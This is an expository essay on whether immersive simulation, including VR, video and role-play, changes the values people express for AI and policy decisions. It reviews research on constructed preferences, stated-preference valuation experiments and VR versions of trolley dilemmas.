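# Can Immersive Simulation of Future Scenarios Improve the Elicitation of Human Values for AI?

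## What would immersive simulation add to asking people what they value?

Value elicitation is any procedure that gets people to express what they value in a form that can guide an AI system or a policy on AI. Developers use it to decide how their systems should behave, and governments use it when they draft AI strategies and laws. In nearly all of these procedures, people read or hear a short description, often of a situation that nobody has yet lived through, and say what they would prefer. With virtual reality, computer-generated characters and staged events, participants could instead spend an hour or a day inside a version of the situation and answer afterwards. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have all studied whether this would make people's answers better or only different, though mostly without AI in mind.

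Developers need to know people's values because a model must have some default behaviour, and technical skill does not settle what that default should be when a user asks for a political argument or sexual content. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define a model's ideal behaviour for everyone. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, while 71% wanted the government to play a part. Governments have also begun to ask the public for its views. In October 2025, more than 11,000 Canadians commented on the country's next AI strategy, according to *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a summary from the federal innovation department (ISED).

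Developers training models usually ask people to compare responses. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes three stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers tune the language model to score well on those predictions. OpenAI had about 1,000 people rank four responses to each prompt, and *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) sets out a multi-stage method for bringing the public's input into training. Surveys reach more people. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) tested 79 economic policies, with arguments for and against. Interviews give people more room to explain their answers. In one study an AI interviewer questioned 80,508 Claude users, and The Next Web's *The largest AI survey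 ever reveals what humans actually want* quotes a question about what AI would do for them if they could wave a magic wand. Deliberation takes longer. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on their local government's use of AI and approved 35 recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

### Answers that people build on the spot

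Each of these methods works best if respondents already have a preference to report. Psychologists have long doubted that they do when the matter is unfamiliar. *The Construction of Preference* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 2006) brings together three decades of research on the alternative, which is that people often construct a preference when asked, using whatever cues are available, even misleading ones. The evidence in an earlier article by Slovic, with the same title, favours the view that a preference does not exist until it is elicited, at least where the options are complex and perhaps unfamiliar.

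Much of that evidence comes from preference reversals, in which two equivalent questions produce opposite rankings. Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets in a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair, one bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. Participants first chose a bet from each pair and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two about equally often, yet 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. This is likely because setting a price draws attention to the amounts of money, while choosing draws attention to the odds.

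The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding but ended up reproducing it, even after controlling for many possible artefacts, including the possibility that people behave differently around psychologists. Researchers eventually eliminated the reversals in markets where participants repeated the task, got feedback and paid heavily for inconsistency. People answering questions about life decades from now have none of these conditions to help them correct inconsistent answers.

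The effect also appears in public policy questions. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When respondents chose between the two, 67% chose the programme that saved more lives. Other respondents saw the same problem with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied that they would choose the programme that saved more lives. A transport ministry could therefore get either result, depending on which form of the question it used.

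Recent work suggests that the data used to train AI systems have the same weakness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses and then, on some trials, secretly showed them the response they had rejected as if it were their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the swaps, and some wrote confident reasons for preferring a response they had rejected. They had little at stake in these texts, and some may have noticed a swap without objecting, so the figure is a poor guide to deeply held values. In earlier experiments with moral and political attitudes, people caught more of the swaps but still missed half to two-thirds of them.

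When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They also distinguish genuine preferences from two other kinds of answer, and this distinction matters a good deal for immersive methods. Some answers are non-attitudes, where the person has no preference and responds only because someone asked. Others are constructed preferences, which partly reflect the considerations that matter to the person but may not survive a change of context. A genuine preference should stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, fit with related attitudes and predict what the person does.

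If someone has no attitude towards a possible future because she cannot picture it, a simulation might give her something to have an attitude about. But if she builds her preference from whatever is salient, she will still do so inside a simulation. The simulation also changes what is salient, probably more than a sentence could.

Plain text is not a neutral baseline either. Slovic cites a proposal that designers of valuation surveys should see themselves as architects of a defensible answer, since respondents may have no finished value to report. A designer who writes three dry sentences also shapes the answer. Satterfield (2001), in *In Search of Value Literacy*, argues that ethical values in particular fit badly with emotionally neutral questions and answers, and looks to narrated and more emotional formats. On this view, a dry question may distort answers as much as a moving one. Her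 subject was the environment, which respondents can have experienced directly, unlike a future scenario.

### Immersion, presence and vividness

Modality is the medium used to present a scenario to the participant, such as text, video or virtual reality. Three further properties within a modality need to be distinguished, because writers on virtual reality often treat them as one.

Immersion is how far a system surrounds the senses and responds to the user's movements. It is a property of the technology, so an engineer could describe it without a user present. *Behavioral Counseling Training for Primary Care Providers* lists the components that Mel Slater and Sylvia Wilbur identified in 1997: how completely the system shuts out the real surroundings, how many senses it addresses, how wide a view it provides, how good the display is, whether the user has a virtual body and how closely the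 scene tracks the user's movement. A headset that follows the user's head is more immersive than the same scene on a flat monitor.

Presence is the user's feeling of being in the simulated place, and it may differ between two people using identical headsets. Following Slater, *Learning Empathy Through Virtual Reality* distinguishes the place illusion, the sense of being somewhere else, from the plausibility illusion, the sense that the events there are really happening. The plausibility illusion depends on how credible the scenario is. Users know throughout that the simulation is not real, and *How immersive virtual reality can become a key tool to advance research* accordingly treats virtual reality as something that can help people with tasks of imagination. Even so, when presence is high, people's bodies and behaviour react much as they would to the real thing.

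Vividness is how concrete, detailed and emotionally engaging a representation is in any medium, though engineers use the word more narrowly for the resolution and richness of a display. Vividness and immersion can occur separately, since a good diary entry is vivid without being immersive and an empty grey corridor in a headset is immersive but hardly vivid. Presence may not need much equipment either. *Presence, flow, and narrative absorption* criticises research on presence for overemphasising technology, and connects presence with the way people lose themselves in a story.

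An experimenter who compares a headset simulation with a short paragraph usually changes immersion, vividness and the amount of information together, so a difference in the answers does not show which of them mattered. If vividness accounts for most of the difference, a well-made film or a few pages of fiction might work as well for far less money.

### From a paragraph to a staged day

In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) note that scenarios about future technology are mostly text, though some researchers use speech or video. A common aim of those papers was to gather people's needs and values. Text is cheap to produce and easy to vary, but readers fill in the missing details differently. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, a proposal for experiments on technologies that do not yet exist, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025)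 point out that some participants will import the setting of science fiction they know. A researcher may therefore believe that everyone answered the same question when one person imagined a film about killer robots and another imagined having longer weekends.

Richer formats take over more of this work from the participant:

| Format | What it supplies | What the participant still has to imagine |
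|---|---|---|
| Text vignette | The facts and rules of the situation | How it looks and sounds, and what living in it feels like |
| Image | The appearance of people and places | What happens before and after |
| Video | Order, pace, voices and faces | Being there, and what would follow from acting differently |
| Virtual reality | Scale, a position in the scene, surroundings that respond to movement | Most physical sensation, and lasting consequences |
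| Conversational avatar | Replies to the participant's own questions and objections | A shared history with the character |
| Live role-play | Other people, real objects, social pressure | Years of habit, and the society outside the room |

The order is rough. An avatar can appear in a headset or on a phone screen, so a conversation may be highly responsive with very little immersion. Mock-ups of future apps fall between an image and a conversation. In one experiment, participants used a mobile app that supposedly offered recommendations from an AI master chocolatier.

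Virtual reality appeals to experimenters more for the control it gives them than for the spectacle. *Virtual Reality for Enhanced Ecological Validity and Experimental Control* (Parsons, 2015) describes a long dispute in psychology between researchers who wanted lifelike situations and researchers who wanted to hold everything constant. A virtual scene can include movement and speech and provoke emotion, yet be identical for every participant or differ in exactly one respect.

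Conversation is harder to standardise. Before chatbots were good enough, experimenters used the Wizard of Oz technique, in which a hidden person plays the machine. Rahwan and colleagues describe robot bosses that blinked and moved their necks automatically while experimenters, watching through cameras, controlled the robots' decisions and speech. The most elaborate simulations are purpose-built habitats that few researchers could afford, where volunteers live as if on Mars, with the same confinement and shortages.

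All of this reduces the variation that comes from participants' private guesses, but it replaces them with the designer's guesses, including some about things nobody knows. For example, a virtual street in an automated city has to have people on it with some expression on their faces, so the designer must decide how cheerful the street looks, which a written description could leave open.

### A citizen changes her answer

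Suppose a researcher asks a citizen whether AI should take over most paid work. The citizen reads one paragraph, which explains that every adult would receive a comfortable income from the state and that anyone could still work unpaid, and she says no.

Many people share her unease. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports on a survey in 37 countries, and *The Meaning of Work in the AI Age* (Imagining the Digital Future Center, 2026) describes a fear among Americans that AI will leave work with little meaning. None of the respondents has lived in the society the citizen read about.

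The researcher then gives her a simulated day in it, compressed into two hours with a headset. She wakes in a flat, collects a child from school at noon and talks to a neighbour, an avatar, who used to be an accountant and now repairs boats. She asks him about money and he answers. In the evening she eats with friends. Afterwards the researcher asks her the original question again, word for word, and she says yes.

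Something in those two hours changed her answer. There are at least five candidates, and several could have acted together.

The simulation may have corrected a misunderstanding. Perhaps she first thought "take over" meant that the law would forbid people to work, or she missed the sentence about income.

She may have had new information. The neighbour told her about boats, school hours and household budgets, none of which was in the paragraph. In principle, a longer text could have included these details.

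Her emotions may have been stronger. It is easy to feel something about an afternoon with a child, but much harder, in two hours, to feel something about who owns the machines and what happens to people who fall out with the owners. She may have stopped considering those questions.

The designer's slant may have caused this. The designer chose to make the neighbour content and the weather fine, but another designer with the same brief could have written a neighbour who drinks. Barnett and colleagues quote the view that scenarios are "always selective and political", even when their makers aim for balance.

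Or she may have wanted to please the experimenter. She has seen how much effort went into the day and can guess that the researcher hopes it made a difference. Rahwan and colleagues warn more generally that participants in immersive studies may pick up the experimenters' own vision of the future and respond to that.

Surveys offer a loose parallel. Anthropic found that 54% of Americans who use AI at work every day worry about job loss from AI, compared with 70% of those who do not use AI at all. Experience may have given the daily users skills or shown them what AI does badly. People who were never very worried may also have taken up AI sooner, and a single survey of different people cannot rule that out. The researcher can rule it out for the citizen by comparing her own answers before and after the simulation, but the other five explanations remain possible.

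## Does virtual reality make stated preferences more reliable?

A stated preference is one that people report in a survey or a hypothetical choice, rather than reveal through a real choice. Economists rely on stated preferences to value things that nobody buys, such as a salt marsh or a quieter street. Some have tried a modest version of the citizen's simulated day, in which they asked different people the same question as text, on a screen or in a headset, and compared the answers. The subjects they asked about are all more familiar than a society without paid work, but these economists have fairly exact tests of whether one set of answers is better than another.

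Researchers use two main kinds of survey to measure stated preferences. In contingent valuation, the researcher describes one change, such as a conservation programme, and asks how much the respondent would pay for it. In a choice experiment, the respondent chooses repeatedly between options that differ in several features, including price, and the researcher uses these choices to estimate what each feature is worth to the respondent.

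The answers can go wrong in several ways that economists can measure. Respondents may choose erratically. They may say they would pay more than they really would (hypothetical bias). They may offer as much to save a small forest as a large one (a lack of scope sensitivity). And they may put a far higher value on losing something than on gaining the same amount of it (gain-loss asymmetry).

### Wanting something more, or choosing more consistently

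The usual model of a choice between two options, A and B, is the logit model. It gives the probability that a respondent picks A:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−μ(V_A − V_B)))

V_A and V_B are the values she places on options A and B. The scale parameter μ represents consistency, meaning how closely her choices follow those values. If μ is zero, she is equally likely to pick either option. If it is very large, she almost always picks the one she values more. Inattention, misreading, and anything that matters to her but that the researcher left out of the model all lower μ.

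With a value gap of 1 and a μ of 1, she picks A 73% of the time. Suppose people who see the options in a headset pick A 88% of the time. The headset could have doubled the value gap, which would mean it changed what people want, or doubled μ, which would mean it helped them choose what they already wanted. The formula contains only the product of the value gap and μ, so we can't distinguish these explanations with any amount of data on this one pair of options.

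Choice experiments avoid part of the problem because each option has several features, including a price. Willingness to pay is the ratio of a feature's weight to the size of the price weight, so μ cancels out. Suppose the text group's choices imply a weight of 1 for a row of trees and −0.1 for each euro of monthly tax. The trees are then worth €10 a month (1 divided by 0.1). If a headset makes choices twice as consistent, both weights double and the trees are still worth €10. If it instead makes people like trees twice as much, only the tree weight doubles and the trees are worth €20. However, the ratio also rises if people in a headset attend less to the price.

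Asking each person the same question more than once also separates differences between people from noise within each person's answers. When 73% of a sample choose A, it may be that 73% of people firmly prefer A, or that everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 73% of the time. If the researcher repeats the question, everyone gives the same answer twice in the first case, but only about 61% do in the second. Repetition still does not separate μ from the value gap.

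To tell whether formats differ in consistency or in the values people express, researchers also use pooled estimation. They fit a single model to the answers from all formats, assuming that values are the same in each and only consistency (μ) differs. If the single model fits about as well as a separate model for each format, the formats probably differ only in consistency. If it fits much worse, people's values differ between formats, and the estimated difference in μ is hard to interpret.

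### A coastline and a street

In *Reducing gain–loss asymmetry* (2009), Bateman, Day and colleagues asked 288 students about a stretch of the Norfolk coast in eastern England, where sea defences determine how much land is nature reserve, farmland or mud that floods at high tide. Each student made 16 choices between the current layout and an alternative that would add to their water bill. One group read the area of each land type in hectares, another watched computer-generated flights over the landscapes, and a third got both. The researchers called the flights virtual reality, but students watched them on an ordinary desktop screen and the flight path was fixed.

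Students who saw the flights chose less erratically. The variance of the error in students' choices was 1.94 with numbers alone, 1.46 with flights alone and 1.20 with both. These figures depend on the model's assumption that money mattered equally to all three groups.

The flights also narrowed the gap between the values students placed on gains and losses. With numbers alone, students valued a lost hectare of reserve at 93p a year and a gained hectare at 22p, a gap of 71p. With flights alone, the values were 49p and 15p, and the gap halved to 35p. Bateman and colleagues suggest that few people can picture a hectare, and that people who are unsure what a change amounts to are reluctant to give up what they have.

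That is plausible, but the improvement looks smaller as a ratio. Students shown numbers valued a loss at about 4.2 times a gain, and those shown virtual flights at about 3.4 times. Most of the narrowing came about because students shown flights valued losses less, which removes an error only if caring more about losses is a mistake. An earlier experiment cited in the paper has a clearer standard. People choosing a health insurance plan from a table of ratings picked an inferior one 45% of the time, and adding visual cues cut this to 16%. Choices about the coast have no correct answer of that kind. Pictures can also leave things out. The students disliked the tidal mud, which supports a great deal of wildlife that a flight over it mostly doesn't show.

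In *Can immersive virtual reality increase respondents’ certainty in discrete choice experiments?*, Mokas, Lizin and colleagues (2021) invited 180 people to a Belgian university to choose between designs for greening an ordinary Flemish street, paid for by a monthly tax of €5 to €50. A third of them read descriptions, a third watched 18-second videos, and a third used headsets to move around the street in virtual reality. Each person made 12 choices and rated their certainty about each on a ten-point scale.

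The headset group was 0.35 points more certain than the text group. It also appeared more consistent. With μ, the measure of consistency, set to 1 for text, the estimates were 1.01 for video and 1.32 for virtual reality. But the reported significance test appears to compare these estimates with zero, when it should compare them with 1, the value for text. The implied margin of error around 1.32 runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.8, so the headset may not have improved consistency at all. The pooled model also fitted clearly worse than separate models for each format. Mokas and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data whether the formats changed people's values, their consistency or both.

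People's willingness to pay suggests that their values changed a good deal:

| Feature (€ per month) | Text | Video | Virtual reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many trees with a high canopy | 3.70 | 6.55 | 9.90 |
| Many trees with a low canopy | 10.69 | 6.51 | 5.57 |
| Greenery on both sides of the street | 12.70 | 11.45 | 15.87 |

People who read about the street were willing to pay nearly three times as much for low trees as for high ones, while people who saw it in virtual reality preferred the high ones. A city would therefore plant different trees depending on which group it asked. Perhaps readers could not imagine how a high canopy would improve the street, and the headset let people see it. The designers may also simply have drawn better-looking tall trees, as the researchers themselves suggest. Testing these explanations would require taking people to real streets with both kinds of tree.

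Presenting options in virtual reality does not always change what people choose. Patterson and colleagues (2017) found no significant difference in choices between written and virtual presentations of neighbourhoods, according to the review of earlier work in *Landscape presentation formats influence consumer’s preferences for origin and botanical variety* (Uldemolins, Maza and de-Magistris, 2025). Unlike with a row of trees, much of what people care about in a neighbourhood, such as the journey to work, is no easier to see in a headset.

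### Yogurt, and the people who felt ill

None of these experiments checked the answers against real payments. Fang, Nayga and colleagues made that comparison in *On the Use of Virtual Reality in Mitigating Hypothetical Bias* (2021), using four-packs of strawberry yogurt. They recruited 256 students outside a university cafeteria in the United States and assigned each to one of five groups. Every student made four choices between an original yogurt, a light yogurt and buying neither, at prices from $1.65 to $4.50. Three groups made hypothetical choices and paid nothing. In the other two, the researchers picked one of the four choices at random, and the student had to buy whatever they had chosen in it.

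The virtual reality groups entered a simulated grocery shop from its car park, pushed a trolley past other shoppers, picked up the packs to read the labels and left through the checkout. When the choices were real, students who wore the headset valued the yogurts about as much as students who read text did, so the headset itself did not seem to make people more willing to spend.

Participants in the real text group valued the original yogurt at $2.59 on average and the light one at $3.01. The table shows how much higher each hypothetical group's values were, first with everyone included and then without the people who felt unwell in the headset.

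| Hypothetical format | Original, everyone | Light, everyone | Original, after removals | Light, after removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | $1.02 | $0.81 | $1.05 | $1.01 |
| Pictures | $0.82 | $1.38 | $0.89 | $1.42 |
| Virtual reality | $0.76 | $0.76 | $0.63 | $0.84 |

Virtual reality had the smallest hypothetical bias for both yogurts, but Fang and colleagues describe the difference from the other formats as statistically insignificant when all participants are included. The standard errors of 21 to 31 cents are about as large as most of the differences.

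They make the stronger claim that virtual reality can significantly reduce the bias among participants who did not suffer much discomfort. Everyone had rated 16 symptoms, including nausea, eyestrain and difficulty concentrating, before and after the task. In the hypothetical headset group, 30 of the 51 participants had a higher symptom score afterwards. When the researchers excluded these 30, the bias for the original yogurt was no longer statistically significant.

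This is weak evidence of a reduction in bias. The estimate for the original yogurt fell by only 13 cents, while its standard error rose from 27 to 37 cents because just 21 people were left, which makes a bias of the same size much harder to detect. The estimated bias for the light yogurt rose. The text group's estimate for the light yogurt also moved by 20 cents, even though nobody had left that group, because the researchers had re-estimated the whole model.

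Removing these participants may also have biased the comparison. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but the researchers removed people for discomfort that arose later, and only from the headset group. They kept the nine people in each of the text and picture groups whose scores also rose. If students who had not yet eaten were both quicker to feel queasy and keener on yogurt, removing them would lower the headset group's average valuation even if virtual reality had made nobody more realistic. If the queasy students were instead less keen on yogurt, removing them would raise the average, and the data do not show which of these happened.

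A fairer design would give everyone a short trial in a headset, let those who feel ill drop out, and only then assign the rest to groups. The result would still apply only to people who tolerate headsets. A company testing yogurt might accept that limit, but a public consultation could hardly leave out the values of everyone who gets dizzy.

### The Amazon in two sizes

The most informative comparison so far is *Can virtual reality enhance scope sensitivity?* (Chung, 2025), a preregistered study, meaning that Chung published the hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. Chung asked people in London what they would give to protect either 20% or 50% of the Amazon rainforest. Most of them will never go there, and surveys about places that respondents will never use often fail to show scope sensitivity, which is the willingness to pay more for a larger benefit. In a review that Chung cites,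 27 of 59 such studies did not find it.

Half the participants put on a headset in a room heated to 32°C, with 70% humidity and a scent of rain on wet soil. For nine minutes they looked around the forest, watched a sloth climb a tree, met an indigenous community, saw logging and opened information panels. The other half watched a recording of the same material on an iPad, in which the panels opened at set times. Both versions ended with a satellite view that zoomed out to show how much forest each programme would protect. After exclusions, the analysis covered 246 people, about two-thirds of them students.

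In virtual reality, the average offer was £7.20 for protecting 20% of the forest and £12.76 for protecting 50%. With video, the averages were £6.27 and £10.49. The median offer rose from £3 to £5 in both groups.

Chung summarises the response as a scope elasticity, which is the proportional change in willingness to pay divided by the proportional change in the amount of forest. Each change is measured against the midpoint of its two values:

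elasticity = (change in willingness to pay ÷ average willingness to pay) ÷ (change in area ÷ average area)

The protected area rises by 30 percentage points, which is 0.857 of its 35% midpoint. After adjustment for income, education and attitudes, offers in virtual reality rose by £5.01, which is 0.504 of the £9.94 average. The proportional rise in offers was therefore 0.588 times the proportional rise in area. For video, the ratio was 0.576.

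An elasticity of 0 would mean that people ignored the size of the programme, and 1 would mean that they valued every part of the forest equally, and so offered 2.5 times as much for 50% as for 20%. The elasticities of 0.588 and 0.576 mean that they offered about 1.67 and 1.66 times as much. This is not necessarily a mistake, since someone may reasonably think that the first fifth of a forest matters more than the next.

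Chung concludes that the two formats are equivalent and recommends video for most surveys because it costs far less. The recommendation is sensible, but "equivalent" is too strong. The video group's offers rose by £4.15, and the headset group's rose by 87p more than that, with a margin of error from £1.65 less to £3.38 more. Virtual reality could therefore have made people considerably more sensitive to scope, or somewhat less, without the experiment detecting it.

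It is also unclear whether either format improved on a written description, because no group received one. The high failure rate in earlier research is not a fair baseline either, because those tests asked different people about different amounts. Here, each participant valued both programmes and could see that one was larger. Most people in that position will offer more for the larger one, if only to be consistent.

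Within the headset group, participants who felt more present in the forest were more sensitive to scope. Those who reported no presence offered about the same for both programmes, while those who reported the most offered £7.14 more for the larger one. Participants who felt more discomfort were less sensitive to scope, and being emotionally moved was not significantly related to sensitivity. People who concentrate hard may both feel more present and think more carefully about the numbers, so these patterns do not show that presence helps people judge scale. If presence did have an effect of this size, the extra presence felt with the headset should have added about £1.50 to the difference between offers for the two programmes. The experiment was too small to confirm that or rule it out.

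Half of each group made real donations from their own money, and the comparison with hypothetical offers ran against Fang's results. Hypothetical offers were 4.6 to 4.9 times as high as real ones with video, and 5.2 to 5.3 times as high in virtual reality. The difference between video and virtual reality may be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that immersion makes people more realistic about money. Scope elasticity was nearly the same for real and hypothetical donations, so people can apparently judge fairly well how much more one programme is worth than another while overstating what they would give to each about fivefold.

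### Immersion, or just a good picture?

Much of the evidence for virtual reality is evidence for visual presentation in general. The students in Norfolk watched a screen, as did participants in a New Zealand study of coastal erosion by Matthews, Scarpa and Marsh (2017), which followed Phillips and Marsh's earlier experiment, *Virtual Reality and Scope Sensitivity in a Choice Experiment About Coastal Erosion* (2015). According to Chung, those who saw computer-generated videos chose less erratically than those who saw text and still images. They were slightly more sensitive to how much of the dunes a programme would restore, but not to the length of a sea wall, which was harder to see. Visuals do not always help. Mokas and colleagues cite one experiment in which images made choices more random than text did, and another in which people understood still images better than video.

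The Amazon experiment suggests why a headset might add little. A person standing among the trees cannot tell whether a fifth or half of the forest will survive, however realistic the heat and birdsong. She learns that from the satellite view, which works just as well on an iPad. A headset is more likely to help people judge how something feels from a particular place, such as a tall tree seen from the pavement. Many questions about society are more like the question of how much forest will survive. For example, an hour in a simulated neighbourhood cannot convey what share of the population lives in one like it.

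In a Spanish experiment on honey, virtual reality had a much larger effect than video, but the result raises doubts about the reliability of the answers. Uldemolins and colleagues had 400 people choose between jars priced from €3.50 to €5.50. Before choosing, one group saw nothing, one saw photographs of a beekeeper at work on a mountainside, one watched a video of the scene and one watched it in a headset. The group that saw nothing would pay €3.12 extra for honey from the region of Aragon rather than from Spain in general. The video group would pay €3.05 extra and the headset group €8.33, which is more than the full price of any jar in the experiment.

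That premium is higher than the price of any jar on offer. The scene contained no written or spoken information, so it is hard to see what participants could have learned to justify it. The researchers present the result as useful to honey producers, who could sell more with immersive storytelling. Differences in how the groups were surveyed could also explain the premium more simply. The first three groups answered online in November 2021, while the headset group answered in person some months later because of pandemic restrictions. Staff were present and the participants expected a small gift, either of which might have affected their answers.

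The headset group's choices were also the most predictable of the four groups', meaning that the researchers' model fitted them best. The headset was therefore the best format for consistency, but people can be consistently wrong, just as a bathroom scale can read five kilos too heavy every morning.

### Trying out transport that does not exist

Respondents already know roughly what yogurt, honey and street trees are, but transport researchers have also used virtual reality to study unfamiliar options. In *An adapted decision field theory model for capturing the impact of experiences*, Hancock, Choudhury and colleagues describe a method in which people choose how to make a journey, take it in virtual reality and then reconsider their choice. The virtual trip matches the travel time, waiting time and comfort in the original description, while sensors record brain activity, eye movements and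 skin conductance. In *Modelling the effect of travel experiences in modal choice using virtual reality*, the options include cars and buses as well as air taxis and the hyperloop, a proposed system of capsules in low-pressure tubes.

This comes closer to the citizen's simulated day than any of the valuation surveys, because the same person answers before and after experiencing something new. Instead of comparing averages between groups, the researchers can see who changes their mind and what happened in between, such as a long wait that someone had accepted on paper.

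However, participants experience only the option they chose, so the study can detect when someone was wrong to pick the air taxi but not when someone was wrong to reject it. A fuller test would have each person try the rejected option too, in random order. Participants can also sit through a ten-minute wait in a headset, but they don't pay for the ticket, and a commenter on the work asked how the method handles fares and tolls. The researchers can't check whether people would buy the real thing, as Fang and Chung did, because nobody can yet sell a seat on a hyperloop.

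## Do people make different moral choices in virtual reality?

Fang and Chung could compare what people said they would pay with what they actually paid. Psychologists who study decisions about killing cannot make that comparison, because they cannot put volunteers in the real situation. For decades they described the situation in a few written sentences and asked people what they thought. From 2011 onwards, some of them rebuilt the same situations in virtual reality, where participants watch the danger approach and act with a lever or a joystick. Many people who reject sacrificing one person to save five when they read about it are willing to do it in the simulation.

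### A lever and a footbridge

The philosopher Philippa Foot introduced the trolley problem in 1967, and Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave it the form that psychologists mostly use. A runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. Most people say pulling the lever is permissible. In Thomson's footbridge version, the bystander stands above the track next to a large man whose body would stop the trolley. She can save the five only by pushing him off, which most people say is impermissible.

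In both cases one person dies and five live. Psychologists call the choice that harms fewer people "utilitarian", after the theory that judges actions by their effects on everyone's welfare. They call a refusal "deontological" when it rests on a rule, such as not killing an innocent person. The labels describe choices rather than motives, so someone who pushes the man in a panic has still made the utilitarian choice.

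*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025) reviews 29 papers, 26 of which report experiments. It concludes that people generally choose the utilitarian option more often in virtual reality than in text, though the size of the difference varies widely. Nearly half of the experiments involve driving, which raises separate questions about self-driving cars. The others mostly use the lever or footbridge version of the trolley problem, and these two versions produce quite different results.

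### Small changes at the lever

In *Virtual morality* (2012), Navarrete, McDonald and colleagues gave participants a trolley problem in virtual reality, using a headset and a joystick that resisted like a real lever. Some had to pull the lever to save five people, while others had to leave it alone to save them. According to Pucci and Gagliardi, 90.5% of the first group and 88.5% of the second saved the five. The researchers found much the same pattern in large earlier surveys, so the headset seemed to change people's choices very little.

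In *Forced-choice decision-making in modified trolley dilemma situations*, Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2014) thought this scene was confusing because the virtual people were out of sight by the time the trolley arrived. They instead put 66 students in the driver's cab, with ten people on one track and one on the other. The students spared the group in 96% of trials, which again matched the usual result from text versions of the dilemma.

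Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people the same moral dilemmas in text and in a simulation. The average participant made the utilitarian choice 76% of the time in text and 95% of the time in the simulation. However, participants saw the simulation on an ordinary monitor, so whatever changed their answers did not require much immersion. Those who read the dilemmas first changed their answers more than those who began with the simulation. The latter tended to repeat their choices in text, perhaps because they had learned something from the simulation that they still believed when reading, or because they wanted to avoid contradicting themselves.

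Pan and Slater (2011), the earliest experiment on Pucci and Gagliardi's list, directly compared two levels of immersion. It replaced the trolley with a gunman in an art gallery and the lever with the controls of a lift. Among participants who had to act, 89% made the utilitarian choice when surrounded by projections, compared with 67% at a desktop screen. Only 36 people took part in the virtual sessions, too few for this difference to be good evidence of an effect of immersion.

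In *Would you do it?* (2020), Niforatos, Palma and colleagues gave 30 people at a Czech university five versions of the lever dilemma, both on paper and in a headset. Participants pulled the lever in 115 of 150 choices on paper (76.7%) and 123 of 150 in virtual reality (82%). The reported test statistic implies that only 12 of the 150 pairs of answers differed, with participants pulling the lever only in virtual reality in ten pairs and only on paper in two. Niforatos and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, but their test treats the 150 pairs as independent when they came from only 30 people.

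Who was on the side track mattered far more than the format. When a child was there, participants pulled the lever 40% of the time on paper and 50% in virtual reality. For every adult, they pulled it at least 80% of the time in both formats. A researcher would have learned from either version that people are especially reluctant to sacrifice children.

### Larger and less predictable changes on the footbridge

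*Virtual Morality* (Francis, Howard and colleagues, 2016) was the first study to stage the footbridge dilemma in a virtual reality headset. Twenty students read the dilemma along with nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds to answer whether pushing the man was morally acceptable, and another ten to answer whether they would do it. Another 20 stood on a virtual bridge with a large man in front of them. After half a minute, a voice told them that a train was coming, and 25 seconds later it suggested pushing the man. They had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing, and then saw the result.

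In writing, 20% of participants said pushing was acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% pushed in the headset. Some later papers compare the 70% with the 20% and others compare it with the 10%, which makes the experiment look like two. When Francis and colleagues repeated it with 60 members of the public, 10% answered yes to each written question and 63.3% pushed in the headset.

The samples were small. In the first experiment, 14 of 20 people pushed and 4 of 20 called pushing acceptable, a gap of 50 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 23 to 77. In the second experiment, the headset group averaged 37.1 on a questionnaire about psychopathic traits such as selfishness, while the text group averaged 30.6. Random assignment would very rarely produce a difference that large. These scores did not predict who pushed, but the two groups may have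 differed in other ways that nobody measured.

Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) found the same effect with a redesigned scene. In their study, 53% of participants pushed a woman off a virtual bridge, while 18% endorsed pushing her in a questionnaire.

*Physical Presence during Moral Action in Immersive Virtual Reality* (Terbeck, Charlesford and colleagues, 2021) found a much smaller gap. It followed Francis and colleagues' design closely, but only 26 of 60 people (43.3%) pushed the man in virtual reality. Of the 47 people who answered on paper, 14 (29.8%) called pushing him acceptable. The difference could easily be chance, since the margin of error runs from about 5 points lower in virtual reality to 32 points higher. Participants had also signed up for either a virtual reality session or a questionnaire, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

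| Experiment | Dilemma | Utilitarian in text | Utilitarian in simulation | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patil and colleagues | Lever and similar | 76% | 95% | 6.0 |
| Niforatos and colleagues | Lever | 77% | 82% | 1.4 |
| Francis and colleagues, students | Footbridge | 20% | 70% | 9.3 |
| Francis and colleagues, public | Footbridge | 10% | 63% | 15.5 |
| Maćkiewicz and colleagues | Footbridge | 18% | 53% | 5.0 |
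| Terbeck and colleagues | Footbridge | 30% | 43% | 1.8 |

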